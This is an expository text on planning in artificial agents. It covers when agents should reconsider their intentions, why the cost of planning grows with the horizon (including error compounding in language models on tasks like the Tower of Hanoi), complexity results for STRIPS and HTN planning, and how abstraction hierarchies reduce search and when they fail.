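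If planning took no time, both agents would reach a lasting hole in ten ticks, and the cautious agent would lose nothing by being cautious. The bold agent therefore does better only when planning is slow enough and the world stable enough for the time saved to outweigh the steps wasted.

### What should prompt an agent to think again?

The agents in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments reconsider at fixed intervals, regardless of what has happened. A traveller should reconsider when the railway announces a cancellation rather than every three hours. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, therefore prefers an override that responds to events, but he thinks Pollack and Ringuette's test depends too much on points. A robot that needs only 3 more points to reach its target score should consider a nearby 3-point hole, even if it is heading for a distant hole worth 10.

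An override could instead compare how desirable the two options are overall. This would work for any task, but deciding whether to deliberate would take the agent nearly as much work as deliberating.

Cariani also considers a rule from Schut and colleagues that compares two rough estimates. The robot divides its average distance from the grid's cells by the number of new holes, and keeps its plan if the result is greater than its distance from its target. With an average distance of 12 and two new holes, the result is 6, so the robot would keep going towards a target 4 steps away but reconsider one 8 steps away. Cariani objects that the rule ignores other things that matter, such as how much the new holes are worth and how near they are.

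He proposes that agents compare only factors they can check at little or no cost, each with its own threshold. If dᵢ measures an option on factor *i* and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor, the agent reconsiders when, for at least one factor:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

The traveller might reconsider taking the train only if another way of getting to the meeting would save more than $30 or more than an hour. It would ignore a coach that was $10 cheaper but consider the free lift. In Cariani's account, an agent compares a new option only with its existing answer to the same question, so the traveller would compare the lift with the train and not with its plans for lunch.

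The rule is practical, but Cariani has not yet tested it against its rivals in simulations. One weakness is that it treats each factor separately. The traveller would ignore a coach that saved $25 and 50 minutes, even though the two savings together might be worthwhile. The traveller would also stop to consider a free lift that arrived at noon, because a large gain on one factor triggers reconsideration even when another factor is disastrous. A designer could reduce both problems by adding a rough overall score, if the agent could calculate it with little computation.

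When an agent changes its mind, it also has to revise the rest of its plan. In Cariani's example, someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical decides to attend a concert in Washington instead, and must then drop the intention to stay in a New York hotel. If the traveller accepts the lift, it should cancel the train and the bus to the station, but it still needs the address of the venue. Recording why each step is in the plan, as partial-order planners do, makes these revisions much easier.

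### Would an ideal reasoner need to commit?

All this assumes that thinking uses limited time and computing power. Bratman and his colleagues accept that an agent with unlimited computing power might be able to work out the best available action at every moment. Such an agent would apparently not need to commit to anything. On Tuesday it would choose the train again if that were still the best choice, and would otherwise be right to change. It might then seem that commitment only compensates for slow thinking, and that faster computers will make it unnecessary.

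For some tasks, an agent can deliberate fully with almost no effort, and Cariani notes that a separate filter is then pointless. But many tasks are too open-ended for full deliberation, such as writing a script or deciding when to change the subject of a conversation. The Tileworld calculation also suggests that a faster agent may be no better off if its world also changes faster.

Coordination gives even a very fast thinker some reason to decide early. The traveller's friend has to decide whether to book a table and can't repeat all the traveller's calculations, so the traveller has to give a definite answer and usually stick to it. Once the friend had booked, an ideal reasoner could count the effects on the friend against any new plan that broke the arrangement. It would then act much as a committed agent does, but without any special resistance to reconsidering. Coordination therefore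 requires even an ideal reasoner to decide in advance and announce its decisions, but only limited agents also need a habit of leaving those decisions alone.

### Is stability a norm of its own?

Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, thinks there are reasons to keep a plan stable beyond saving limited time and effort. He asks why giving a plan special stability is not "a kind of bad faith", and answers by appealing to self-governance, as he does for means-end coherence. An agent that governs itself over time has some reason to keep its earlier plans, which supports what he calls a modest conservatism about them.

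Bratman had earlier offered a more practical account, which Cariani quotes, in which an agent is rational not to reconsider a plan if not reconsidering comes from general habits that are reasonable for the agent to have. For example, a traveller who has booked a train may walk past a poster for a cheaper coach without reading it. This costs the traveller some money but is not irrational, because someone who stopped to read every poster would be worse off overall.

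The two accounts differ when reconsidering takes no effort. Suppose the traveller learns by chance that the coach is better overall, even after counting the trouble of changing, and that nobody is relying on it to take the train. A good habit of saving effort gives it no reason to stay with the train, and it should clearly switch. Any further norm of stability must therefore be weak enough to allow the switch.

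Such a norm might matter more when neither option is better. Someone who can't rank medicine above law might switch from one to the other every year. No single switch has to be a mistake, but after six years they would be qualified for neither career. Sticking to one choice would let them finish something, as well as save thinking. Stability would still be valuable for its results, so this case doesn't require a separate norm.

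Sticking to a plan is therefore best understood as a useful habit, and reconsidering needlessly is a different kind of fault from means-end incoherence. A traveller that needlessly spends Tuesday evening comparing trains again wastes the evening, but its intentions and beliefs are still coherent.

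## Why do plans become harder to make as they reach further ahead?

Agents leave plans unfinished partly because the work of planning can grow much faster than the length of the plan. Planning more steps ahead can give an agent more sequences of actions to search, more steps to carry out, more outcomes to prepare for and more chances to make a mistake. These difficulties often occur together, but a plan can have one without the others.

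### More sequences to search

An agent with b choices at each step has b × b possible sequences of two steps, and bᵈ sequences of d steps. With three choices at each step, the number of twenty-step sequences is:

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

An agent that chooses among three actions at each step has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of twenty steps. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would take about 58 minutes to check them all. For thirty steps, it would need about six and a half years. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about six steps further ahead in the same time.

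Planning is easier than the number of possible sequences suggests when many of them lead to the same state. A program that remembers which states it has reached needs to search onward from each of them only once. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player has at most three legal moves at any point. The shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves, so there are at most 3¹⁰²³ sequences of that length, a number with 489 digits. But each disc must be on one of three pegs, and the rules fix the order of the discs on each peg, so the puzzle has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 positions, and a computer can easily explore them all.

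A puzzle with twenty discs has 3²⁰ positions, the same 3.5 billion as before. Adding discs increases this number, whereas looking further ahead increases the number of sequences.

### More steps to carry out

Some plans are long even when the agent has nothing to search for. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced the Tower of Hanoi in 1883, and its shortest solution is easy to work out. Let T(n) be the number of moves it takes with n discs. As with three discs, the smaller ones must all go to the spare peg first, which takes T(n − 1) moves. The largest disc then moves once, and the others need another T(n − 1) moves to join it. Therefore:

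T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1), so T(n) + 1 doubles with each extra disc. Since T(1) + 1 = 2, the solution is T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

| Discs | Moves | Time at one move a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 billion years |

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs takes over a million moves, even for a player who knows the solution perfectly. Deciding on those moves is much less work. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) describes a planner whose running time on this puzzle grows only as a fixed power of the number of discs, instead of doubling with each one. The planner uses *macros*, which are stored sequences of actions treated as single actions. It needs at most nine macros per disc, one for each combination of starting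 and finishing peg, so twenty discs need at most 180. It builds each disc's macros from those for the next smaller disc.

Macros can give some long plans short descriptions, but Bäckström and Jonsson (2014) prove in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* that not every long plan has a short description from which an agent can efficiently read off the actions.

### More outcomes to prepare for

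If each step has two possible outcomes, and the agent prepares a separate continuation for each outcome, a plan of d steps has up to 2ᵈ branches. The eight primitive actions of the train journey could give 256 branches, and a twenty-step plan could have 1,048,576.

The agent can often merge branches. A traveller on the platform needs the same remaining plan whether it came by bus or taxi. If a failed step leaves everything as it was, the agent can also replace many branches with one instruction to repeat the step until it works. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) allows plans with such loops, provided that nothing that happens during the plan can lead to a state from which the plan can no longer reach the goal. If every possible outcome has some chance of occurring each time, such a plan succeeds with probability 1, although there may be no limit on how long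 it takes.

An agent can merge branches only if it can tell which state it is in. Otherwise, it must plan for sets of states that it might be in. Three yes-or-no facts give 8 states and 256 sets of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of sets has 309 digits.

An agent can also limit the number of contingencies it prepares for. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) looks for the best plan with at most a chosen number of branch points. A plan with three two-way branch points has at most four endings, however many steps it contains. The traveller might prepare for a cancelled train, a lost ticket and a wrong address, and deal with anything else if it happens. This is sensible when the other problems are unlikely or easy to solve when they arise.

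### More chances to fail

If each step of a plan succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the plan, then a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. When each step is 99% reliable, a ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with a given probability of success s:

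H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A plan can have 69 steps and a 50% chance of success if each step is 99% reliable, or 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. A small improvement in the reliability of single steps can therefore make a very large difference to long plans.

This calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption on language models with a task that required no planning. They gave the models a list of words with a number for each, told them which word to look up on each turn, and asked them to keep a running total. Among models that answered without reasoning first, the best was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on, and it rose further when the researchers put false totals into the record of earlier turns. Earlier mistakes did not have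 this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fitted their data poorly. They tested language models on repetitive tasks that included the Tower of Hanoi. In their account, small inaccuracies build up inside a model and produce a wrong answer once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, one for the amount of noise (r) and one for the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If the second is 2, a model's accuracy on a task of length c is:

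accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate of 1%, using a value of r that makes the two agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% |

If the second account is right, good results on short tasks are a poor guide to where performance will start to fall. The formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one version of a task, so it isn't a general law.

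### Detecting and repairing errors

The other assumption is that errors are fatal, which they often aren't. A traveller who notices they are on the wrong platform can usually walk to the right one. The next table shows the effect of being able to repeat a failed step once, without harm, in a plan of 100 steps that each have a 99% chance of success.

| What the agent does | Chance that the plan succeeds |
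|---|---|
| Never checks | 37% |
| Notices 90% of errors and tries again | 90% |
| Notices every error and tries again | 99% |

In the middle row, most of the remaining failures come from errors the agent never notices, so more retries would help little and better checking would help more. The agent can't retry a step that it can attempt only once, such as catching the last train, so it has to check beforehand that it has what it needs.

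Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used repetition to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs. They asked a language model for each move separately, several times over, until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability:

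pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. In the actual run, the model made an error in roughly one of every thousand short answers, and a lead of three was enough to complete the puzzle without a mistake.

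Voting works only if separate answers don't tend to contain the same error. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, but one move still took eighteen rounds of voting. They also gave the model the strategy in advance, so their result is good evidence that a system can reliably carry out a very long plan, but not evidence that it could have found the plan.

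### How hard is planning in general?

Computer scientists measure how hard it is to find a plan by how the time or memory a program needs grows, in the worst case, with the size of the problem's description. A problem is in the class *PSPACE* if a program can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, however long it takes. It is *PSPACE-complete* if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

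Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. His proof covers the simplest form of STRIPS planning, in which the agent knows the starting state, the result of every action is certain, and a list of yes-or-no facts describes each state.

The memory part of the proof is simple. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Any longer plan would visit some state twice, and the agent could skip the steps between the two visits. To check whether a plan of up to 1,024 steps connects two states, a program can pick a middle state and check each half separately, splitting the halves in the same way. After ten levels of splitting, each piece is at most one action. The program needs to store only a few states per level, but it may have to try every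 possible middle state at every level, which can take an enormous amount of time.

Bylander showed that planning is as hard as anything else in PSPACE by translating the workings of a computer with limited memory into a planning problem. Facts describe the contents of the memory, actions carry out the computer's operations, and the goal is for the computer to accept its input. A fast method for every planning problem would therefore also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

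Planning becomes harder still if the agent is uncertain about what will happen or what state it is in. Rintanen completed this part of the picture for plans that must be certain to reach the goal:

| Results of actions | What the agent can observe | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, from a known start | Nothing further needed | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain | The whole state | Exponential time |
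| Uncertain | Nothing | Exponential memory |
| Uncertain | Part of the state | Doubly exponential time |

If most computer scientists are right that some problems in PSPACE can't be solved quickly, these results rule out a planner that is fast on every problem. An ordinary problem, such as planning a trip to a meeting, can still be easy, because the worst cases may be very different from it. In the blocks world, for example, an agent can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants from the bottom up. With 300 blocks, this takes at most 600 moves and almost no computation.

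Finding the *shortest* plan for the blocks is much harder than finding any plan. According to *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, the same is true of many standard test domains. A program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete. This means that a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method for solving the problem that is fast in every case. An agent that accepts a good enough plan may therefore avoid most of the difficulty.

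Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) explain in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that some of these problems are hard because their plans contain very many simple actions, and others because their plans are short but each action is very complicated. They separate the two by making each problem's description as long as its plan, so that a million-step plan counts as a million-symbol problem. If the effects of each action are easy to work out, planning is then NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete. Some of the difficulty in the original result therefore comes from plan length alone.

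### When a longer horizon makes little difference

Someone who has to take a tablet every morning for a year has a plan of 365 steps, but can state it in one sentence. Extending it to two years would double the number of steps without adding anything to work out. The person would have more chances to forget a tablet, but this would matter little if missing one did no harm.

A long plan is also easier if the agent can undo its steps. No move in the Tower of Hanoi leads to a dead end, because the player can always reverse it. A player who starts by putting the smallest disc on the wrong peg, and notices at once, can move it straight to the correct peg and lose only one move. But a player who moves the whole stack of twenty discs to the wrong peg needs another 1,048,575 moves to correct the mistake. Being able to undo steps helps most when the agent finds its errors early.

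The number of steps matters less when the parts of a plan barely affect each other. Suppose an agent has ten errands of five steps each, with three choices at every step. Planning all fifty steps together would mean searching 3⁵⁰ sequences, or about 7 × 10²³. If the errands don't affect each other, the agent can plan them separately and consider only 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 sequences. Errors also do less damage. If each step is 99% reliable, there is a 39% chance that at least one errand will fail, but the agent can expect to complete about 9.5 of the ten.

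Pollock thinks an agent could manage a master plan of 10,000 steps because it could plan for most of its goals separately. He mentions a leading planning program of the late 1990s that had found a plan of only 105 steps, but that program was solving a single problem.

### Time, steps and structure

A plan's structural complexity is the number of choices, branches and connections between steps that the agent must consider. It differs from the plan's duration and its number of steps.

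| Task | Time | Steps | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a cask with whisky, store it and bottle it | 12 years | 3 | A fixed sequence |
| Take a tablet every day | 1 year | 365 | One repeated action |
| Solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs | 17 minutes | 1,023 | One method, applied to smaller and smaller stacks |
| Solve Sussman's blocks problem | 3 seconds | 3 | Two subgoals that interfere |

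The whisky takes far longer than anything else in the table but needs hardly any planning. The wait gives the world more time to change, so the distiller might worry about fires or the price of whisky in twelve years. The blocks problem takes only three seconds, but the agent has to work out the right order for its moves.

One of these quantities can increase while the others barely change. If the Friday meeting moves to next month, the traveller's plan covers more time but has the same steps. If the traveller also has to collect a colleague from a flight that may be late, the plan gains only a step or two, but the traveller now has to decide which train to take if the flight is delayed and how long to wait before leaving without the colleague.

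## How does a hierarchy make long plans manageable, and when does it fail?

Dividing a long problem into separate parts can greatly reduce search. With three choices at each step, a twenty-step problem has about 3.5 billion possible sequences, while four independent five-step problems have a total of 4 × 3⁵ = 972. A list of errands is already divided, but in most problems the agent has to work out where to divide the problem before it knows the solution.

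A hierarchy lets the agent first make a short *abstract plan*, which leaves out most of the details, and then fill in each step separately. If the abstract plan has four steps, with three choices at each, there are 3⁴ = 81 sequences to consider. If each step is then filled in with five actions, again with three choices at each, that adds 4 × 3⁵ = 972 sequences, for a total of 1,053.

The smaller problems also have to be fairly equal in length. If an agent divides the twenty steps into three problems of two steps and one of fourteen, the long one alone has almost 4.8 million possible sequences.

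### From exponential to linear search

An agent can save even more by using several levels. Suppose that each step at one level becomes k steps at the level below, and that the agent has b choices at each step. A finished plan of n steps then requires (n − 1) ÷ (k − 1) small searches, each over bᵏ sequences:

total search = (n − 1) ÷ (k − 1) × bᵏ

The table assumes three choices per step. The third column has a single abstract level that divides the problem into equal parts, and the last column has enough levels that each step expands into only two.

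| Steps in the plan | No hierarchy | One abstract level | Each step becomes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43,046,721 | 405 | 135 |
| 64 | about 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 59,049 | 567 |
| 256 | about 1.4 × 10¹²² | 731,794,257 | 2,295 |

In the last column, a plan four times as long takes about four times as much search. Richard Korf in 1987 and Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that a hierarchy can turn exponential search into linear search in this way. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, list the conditions that Knoblock's result assumes:

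- The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the plan's length.
- Each level has k times as many steps as the one above it.
- The subproblems are all the same size.
- The finished plan is the shortest possible, or at most a fixed number of times longer.
- The planner never has to undo a choice outside the subproblem it is working on.

The Tower of Hanoi meets all of them. At the top level, the planner ignores every disc except the largest, so the plan is a single move. At the next level it brings back the second-largest disc, which has to move out of the way first and return afterwards, making three moves. Bringing back the third makes seven. When Montgomery and Durfee ran a program on the puzzle, its running time grew exponentially with the length of the solution if it used no hierarchy, but only linearly if it used one. (The length of the solution still doubles with each disc.)

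They also simulated a group of agents that solved the subproblems at the same time. The elapsed time then grew only with the logarithm of the solution's length, but the number of agents needed grew in proportion to that length. Likewise, once a team planning the trip has agreed on the train, one person can buy the tickets while another looks up the address.

These savings depend partly on the search method used for comparison. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, found that the reduction was exponential for breadth-first search, which covers the whole space of possibilities, but smaller for depth-first search, which follows one line at a time. The saving is smaller still, though useful, against a program that remembers the positions it has reached. With ten discs, such a program has at most 59,049 positions to explore, while the formula gives about 9,200 sequences for a hierarchy.

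### Ignoring the details first

One kind of hierarchy uses the same actions at every level but ignores some of their preconditions at first. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) introduced it in ABSTRIPS, a modified version of STRIPS. Each precondition has a number that indicates how critical it is. The planner first makes a plan that satisfies only the most critical preconditions, then restores the others level by level and inserts whatever actions they require.

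On the trip, the traveller's location might be the most critical fact, followed by the ticket and then the address.

| Preconditions that count | Plan |
|---|---|
| Location | Go to the platform, take the train, walk to the venue |
| Location and ticket | **Buy a ticket**, go to the platform, take the train, walk to the venue |
| Location, ticket and address | Buy a ticket, **look up the address**, go to the platform, take the train, walk to the venue |

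The planner chooses a route to the city before working out how to find the address. If it started with the address, it could work out several detailed ways to find a building in a city it couldn't reach.

A detail, in this sense, is something the agent can almost always arrange later, and what counts as one depends on the problem. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. The robot can usually ignore doors when planning, because it can open them when it reaches them. But if its goal is to close a certain door, it may need to plan a route to that door, so doors are no longer a detail.

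### Replacing a task by its subtasks

In the other kind of hierarchy, the top steps are high-level actions, which the planner replaces with more specific ones. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) describes an early system of this kind, NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies). NOAH began with a one-step plan, in effect "solve the given goal", and expanded it into more and more detailed actions. Like the partial-order planners described earlier, it ordered actions only where it had to.

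NOAH also kept every level of the plan after it finished planning. It was designed to guide a person through a task, and the stored levels let it give broad instructions to someone who knew the work and detailed ones to a beginner. If something went wrong partway through, it could resume planning from that point.

*Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning grew out of systems like NOAH. An HTN problem has three parts, which de Silva, in *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes*, sets out formally:

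- An *initial state*, which is a set of facts.
- A *task network*, which is a set of tasks to perform, with constraints on them. A constraint may say that one task comes before another, or that some fact must hold before, after or between tasks.
- A *domain*, which contains STRIPS-like descriptions of the primitive actions and a set of *methods*. A method is a recipe that pairs a high-level action with a task network for carrying it out.

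An HTN problem therefore asks the planner to perform certain tasks, whereas a STRIPS problem asks it to reach a certain state. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a high-level action in the network.
2. Pick a method for it, replace the action with the method's subtasks, and add the method's constraints.
3. Repeat until only primitive actions remain.
4. Find an order for them that satisfies all the constraints and preconditions.
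5. If this fails at any point, go back and try another method.

Here are some methods for the trip.

| High-level action | Method | Subtasks | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get to the meeting | By train | Book the journey, reach the station, travel to the city, find the venue | Reach the station before travelling |
| Get to the meeting | By plane | Book a flight, reach the airport, fly to the city, find the venue | Reach the airport before flying |
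| Book the journey | Online | Pick a train, pay for the ticket | In that order |
| Reach the station | By bus | Take the bus, walk to the platform | In that order, and the buses are running |
| Reach the station | By taxi | Take a taxi, walk to the platform | In that order, and the traveller has the fare |
| Travel to the city | Direct | Board the train, get off | In that order |
| Find the venue | On foot | Look up the address, walk there | In that order |

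Suppose the buses are on strike. The planner starts with "get to the meeting" and chooses to go by train, which gives it four subtasks. It replaces "book the journey" with picking a train and paying. For "reach the station", the strike rules out the bus, so it chooses a taxi. It then expands the last two subtasks, which leaves eight primitive actions.

The planner still has to put these steps in order. Boarding requires a ticket, so paying comes before boarding. Walking to the venue requires being in the city, so it comes last. The traveller can look up the address at any time before the walk, so the planner may place that step between paying for the ticket and taking the taxi, even though it belongs to a different high-level action from either.

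The train methods contain nine primitive actions, which could form over 43 million eight-action sequences. Preconditions would rule out most of these, but the HTN planner never considers them. Once it has chosen the train, it only has to decide between the bus and the taxi and then order the actions.

PRS, the system that picks plans from a library as it acts, uses much the same kind of recipe. De Silva explains that an HTN planner, by contrast, expands the whole plan before the agent acts. This takes more time, but the planner can detect that the 5:30 train is impossible to catch before the agent buys a ticket for it.

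### An abstract plan that leads nowhere

Suppose the only train that arrives in time leaves at 5:30. The first bus to the station leaves at 6:00, and the traveller lives too far away to walk and can't afford a taxi. The traveller could instead take a 7:30 flight, and an airport bus runs early enough to catch it. "Book the journey, reach the station, travel to the city, find the venue" is a good abstract plan, but the traveller can't carry out its second step in time for the train.

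This hierarchy lacks the *downward refinement property*, which Bacchus and Yang define in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one. The trip has a detailed solution, flying, but the planner can't reach it from the abstract plan for the train, so it must abandon that plan and go back to the top level.

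The later the planner notices the mistake, the more work it wastes. If it compares fares and looks up the address before refining "reach the station", all of that work is wasted, but if it starts with "reach the station", it wastes very little. A planner should therefore first refine the step that is most likely to fail.

Bacchus and Yang measure how often a hierarchy misleads a planner by the probability p that the planner can refine a given abstract plan to the next level. The downward refinement property corresponds to p = 1. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, report that Bacchus and Yang found the expected search to be linear when p is close to 0 or 1. In between, it rises considerably and can be somewhat higher than with no hierarchy.

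Suppose each abstract plan has three possible refinements, each with probability p of leading further. The model assumes that a solution exists. If p is 0.1, an average of only 0.3 refinements lead further, so the planner soon detects a wrong choice. If p is 0.95, almost every choice is right. But if p is 0.4, an average of 1.2 lead further, and the planner can follow a wrong choice through many levels before it fails. A hierarchy whose abstract plans usually fail early can therefore waste less time than one whose plans often fail only after many levels of refinement.

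### Parts that interfere when refined

Even a plan that the planner can refine may not divide the problem into independent parts. Two steps that look independent at the top level may both need the same cash, vehicle or hour of the morning, in which case the planner has to plan them together.

If two of the four five-step problems in the earlier example interfere, the planner has to search their ten steps as one problem, and the total rises from 972 sequences to 59,535. If all four interfere, the total returns to 3.5 billion, and the planner has also wasted the effort of making the abstract plan.

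Knoblock's program ALPINE reduces one form of interference by choosing the levels of a hierarchy automatically. It arranges them so that filling in details never changes a fact the plan established at a higher level. Knoblock calls this *ordered monotonicity*. This property would stop a planner from selling the train ticket to pay for a taxi, if having the ticket is a higher-level fact. But it doesn't guarantee that the planner can pay for the taxi another way.

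Bäckström and Jonsson show that a hierarchy can fail badly even if it has both ordered monotonicity and downward refinement. Their example amounts to a stack of paired switches, all off at the start. The agent can change the switches in the bottom pair at any time. In each higher pair, it can change switch A only while both switches in the pair below are off, and switch B only while both are on. The goal is to have both switches in the top pair on.

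The quick solution is to turn on A first, while everything below is still off, then turn on the pair below and finish with B. An agent that does this at every level changes each switch once. If it starts with B instead, it has to turn on the pair below and then turn it off again before it can change A. Turning that pair off takes as many moves as turning it on, so each added pair more than doubles the number of moves.

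| Switches | Moves if A is the higher-level fact | Moves if B is the higher-level fact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 40 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

The two hierarchies differ only in which switch of each pair the planner deals with first. ALPINE may produce either, since both satisfy its rules. Bäckström and Jonsson also prove that finding which of the hierarchies ALPINE allows gives the shortest plan is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always works. An ordinary partial-order planner that prefers actions already in the plan solves the switch problem quickly without a hierarchy.

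This problem is artificial, and Knoblock reports that ALPINE's hierarchies shortened both the search and the solutions in several test domains, including a robot's world of rooms and a machine shop. But the problem shows that Knoblock's fourth condition, on the length of the finished plan, doesn't follow from the others. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments, abstraction made planning more efficient only when the planner could refine most abstract plans. Otherwise, it sometimes made planning slower.

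### Judging a plan before refining it

All these planners would do better if they could tell whether an abstract plan was good before filling in its details. To do that, they need a description of what each high-level action does. This is harder to write than a description of a primitive action, because the result depends on how the agent carries out the high-level action. For example, the traveller can reach the station early with little money left by taking a taxi, or later with most of its money by taking the bus.

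Marthi, Russell and Wolfe propose describing a high-level action by the set of states that the agent could reach by some method of carrying it out. They call this an *angelic* semantics because the agent will make any choices the description leaves open, and will make them in its own favour. For example, the traveller doesn't know yet whether it will take the bus or the taxi, but it will make that choice itself.

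Let Reach(s, h) be the set of states that the agent can reach from state s by some way of carrying out the high-level action h. For a plan of two high-level actions, the agent finds every state it could reach with the first, then every state it could reach from those with the second. An abstract plan works if the final set contains a goal state. By definition, at least one way of carrying out the plan then succeeds, so abstract solutions automatically satisfy downward refinement.

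Exact sets may be too large or complicated to write down, so the planner uses an optimistic set that may contain too much and a pessimistic set that may contain too little:

Pessimistic(s, h) ⊆ Reach(s, h) ⊆ Optimistic(s, h)

The planner can reject the plan and all its refinements if no state in the optimistic set meets the goal, and it can accept the plan immediately if some state in the pessimistic set does. It needs to look at the details only if neither is true.

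Suppose the traveller leaves home at 6:00 with $30 and will buy its ticket at the station. The bus costs $3 and arrives at 6:40, while a taxi costs $25 and arrives at 6:15. The exact set for "reach the station" therefore has two members:

- at the station at 6:15 with $5
- at the station at 6:40 with $27

A designer might describe the action more loosely. The optimistic description could allow the traveller to arrive at either 6:15 or 6:40 with either $5 or $27, in any combination. The pessimistic description could include only the bus. The next table shows what the planner can conclude about four trains.

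| Train | Fare | Does an optimistic state catch it? | Does a pessimistic state catch it? | Before refining | After refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:10 | $5 | No | No | Reject | |
| 6:30 | $5 | Yes | No | Undecided | Accept, by taxi |
| 6:30 | $20 | Yes | No | Undecided | Reject |
| 6:50 | $20 | Yes | Yes | Accept | |

The planner settles two of the four cases without considering how the traveller will get to the station. The $20 train at 6:30 remains undecided because the optimistic description includes arriving at 6:15 with $27, which would require both the taxi's speed and the bus's fare. A more exact description would have ruled this train out but taken more work to write and use.

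The savings grow with the length of the plan. If an abstract plan has ten steps and the agent could carry out each one in two ways, rejecting the plan rules out 1,024 refinements at once. Accepting it is just as useful, because the planner can then pick a state that the agent can certainly reach after each step and solve the steps as separate small problems. It never has to revisit one step because another has failed.

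All of this depends on correct descriptions. A pessimistic set that includes one state too many can lead the planner to commit to a plan that doesn't work. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (de Silva, Sardina and Padgham, 2017) shows how a program can extract some of the information from the methods themselves, by working out what must be true after every successful way of carrying out an action. After "reach the station", for example, the traveller is on the platform whether they came by bus or taxi. The procedure requires that no action appear among its own subtasks, directly or indirectly.

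Angelic descriptions also cover only outcomes the agent can choose. The traveller can choose the bus but not whether it is late. If the bus might arrive at either 6:40 or 7:00, listing both times as reachable would wrongly imply that the traveller can choose between them. The agent needs a plan that works for every outcome it can't control, or at least for the likely ones.

### When the world changes halfway down

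A hierarchy can also lead an agent to act on an outdated assumption while it is carrying out a plan. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, discuss agents that fly simulated military aircraft and have more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested over ten levels deep. In one example, an agent counts the aircraft in the area, finds that the enemy has more, and chooses a defensive attack. One enemy plane then flees, so the sides are equal and under its rules the agent should switch to an offensive attack. But the agent stored the old count as an assumption within a subtask, and it continues the defensive attack unless something makes it count again.

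A programmer could write a rule for every such case, but would have to foresee how each assumption depends on facts at every level above it. This would undo much of the hierarchy's benefit, which is that people can write each subtask without thinking about all the others. Wray and Laird instead have the system record which higher-level facts a subtask relied on. If one of those facts changes, the system drops the subtask and the agent works it out again. The agent sometimes repeats work unnecessarily, but it doesn't act on a count that is out of date.

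### How hard is HTN planning?

HTN planning is in general harder than STRIPS planning, even though people introduced methods to save search. In the 1990s Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that HTN planning is *undecidable*, which means that no program can determine, for every HTN problem, whether it has a solution. A program can try longer and longer decompositions, and will eventually find a solution if there is one, but if there is none, it may go on forever. With STRIPS planning, a program can always determine whether there is a solution, because the number of states is finite.

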